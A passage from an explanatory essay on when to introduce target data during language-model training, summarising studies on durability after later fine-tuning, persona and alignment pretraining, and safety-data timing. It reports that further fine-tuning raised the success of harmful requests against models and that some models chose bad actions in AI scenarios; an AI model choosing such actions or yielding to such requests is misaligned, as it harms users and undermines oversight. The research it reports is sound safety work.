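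The loss on the target text hardly changed, and sometimes fell when target data was scarce. A developer could therefore fine-tune on 99% target data and 1% web text and still keep much of the model's general ability. That mix is almost the reverse of the one that combines 5,000 formal conversations with a million chatty ones.

### How much survives later training

A model often gets further training after it has learned the target behaviour, for example when its developer adds a skill or a customer adapts it to a new task. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this further training affects the target data's influence.

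Their main models had 135 million parameters and went through three stages: pretraining on about 10 billion tokens of web text, training on target data, and further training on something else. In one experiment, the target data was written music and the last stage used 200 million tokens of chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the music they moved into pretraining, and every model was trained on each music token exactly once.

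Moving more of the music into pretraining made the loss on music worse immediately after the second stage. But after the chemistry training, those models predicted music better than the ones trained on all of it in the second stage. This happened with 30 million, 150 million and 300 million tokens of music. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about performance right after the second stage or after later training on other data.

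In another experiment, the second stage continued until the loss on music stopped improving, regardless of how much music was in the pretraining data. All the models then had nearly the same loss on music, but those with more early exposure retained more of it after the chemistry training. A developer who tests a model only at the end of target training therefore can't tell how durable the new behaviour is. Early exposure also helped when the target data consisted of instructions, and in models with a billion parameters.

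Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a × b. Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow. A model that saw no music in pretraining has no music-specific features to strengthen, so it has to learn music by altering features it also uses for other text. The chemistry training then alters those features again.

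A small amount of early exposure to the target data can prevent this. If a feature has strength β in the target data, and that data makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's effective strength is α × β. The model learns the feature if that product exceeds a threshold, so a strong feature can be learned even when α is small. Chemistry text doesn't use the music-specific features, so training on it doesn't change them.

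The protection disappears if the later data uses the same features. For example, later training on chatty conversations would use the features that determine how the assistant addresses people, so the theory predicts that it would overwrite formal address. The experiments didn't test later data that contradicts the target behaviour.

Early exposure can also improve the immediate result if it is added to the usual fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek and colleagues (2026) repeated 300 million tokens of specialised text throughout a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on the same text. Loss on unseen text of the same kind was 0.8% to 2% lower than with fine-tuning alone, and replaying generic data during fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The models with early exposure saw the target data more often in total than those that were only fine-tuned, whereas Feng and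 colleagues kept the total fixed.

With smaller samples, too much repetition reversed the advantage. For 30 million tokens, introducing the specialised text only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. With 3 million tokens, even this caused overfitting. If the 5,000 formal conversations average 400 tokens each, they total only 2 million tokens. The developer could show them a few times during pretraining, but neither study tested whether a sample spread so thinly through pretraining would have a lasting effect.

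### Values introduced early or late

Music prediction is only distantly related to values, which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested more directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a set of principles and had a language model add short first-person comments based on them to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the tokens. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final phase. Both then had the same fine-tuning.

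The model with early exposure chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about AI 19 percentage points less often than the other model, although the training hadn't targeted those dilemmas. It also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the principles. With smaller models and less pretraining, the advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. But late exposure was at least as good at teaching a model to resist attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests.

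The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations expressed the same character as the comments, so the early data didn't substitute for matching data later in training.

Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all the models, though those with early exposure kept their lead. Resistance to harmful requests was more fragile. On one test, the success rate of such requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. This is replay in the opposite direction, because it repeats earlier target data during later training.

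*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also found that further fine-tuning quickly erased a habit of safety reflection that a model had learned only after pretraining. The habit lasted better when the model had learned it both during and after pretraining.

The case for starting early is weaker in Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, then tested whether the models chose a good or a bad action in various scenarios. After identical fine-tuning and preference tuning, a model trained on such documents throughout its earlier training chose the bad action 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for a model trained on them only in the last 1% of that earlier training, which used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

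The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so the two-point difference could be chance. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, who found that early exposure had a larger advantage on values in larger models and with more pretraining. Tice and colleagues found little advantage in a model more than twice as large as the largest one Minder and colleagues tested. The disagreement might come from the kind of data, since one team used documents about AI systems and the other used comments in the model's own voice.

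An earlier start isn't always better either. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through. With ordinary text generation, the pretrained models were safer when the safety data started later. With a method that steers away from text the model associates with a warning tag, the earliest start was best. A later start also meant less safety data in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

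### Who trains the model last

If nobody will train the public-service assistant again, the developer should put the formal conversations in the last stage, where they have the strongest immediate effect. Adding some web text to that stage would help the model keep its general abilities. Replaying generic conversations is riskier, because their chatty replies to similar requests would teach the opposite behaviour unless a cue separated the two sources.

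If the developer plans another training stage, that stage should include some of the formal conversations too. A 5% share of safety examples was enough to restore resistance to harmful requests, so 5% is a reasonable starting point, though it may be too little if the new data is chatty. The developer should also check whether the preference pairs favour informal replies, and test for formal address again after the last stage.

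A developer who releases the model for others to fine-tune can't control how it is trained later. Showing the model the target data early is one of the few protections available to that developer, but it requires access to pretraining, and nobody has shown that it works for a sample this small or against later data that teaches the opposite behaviour.
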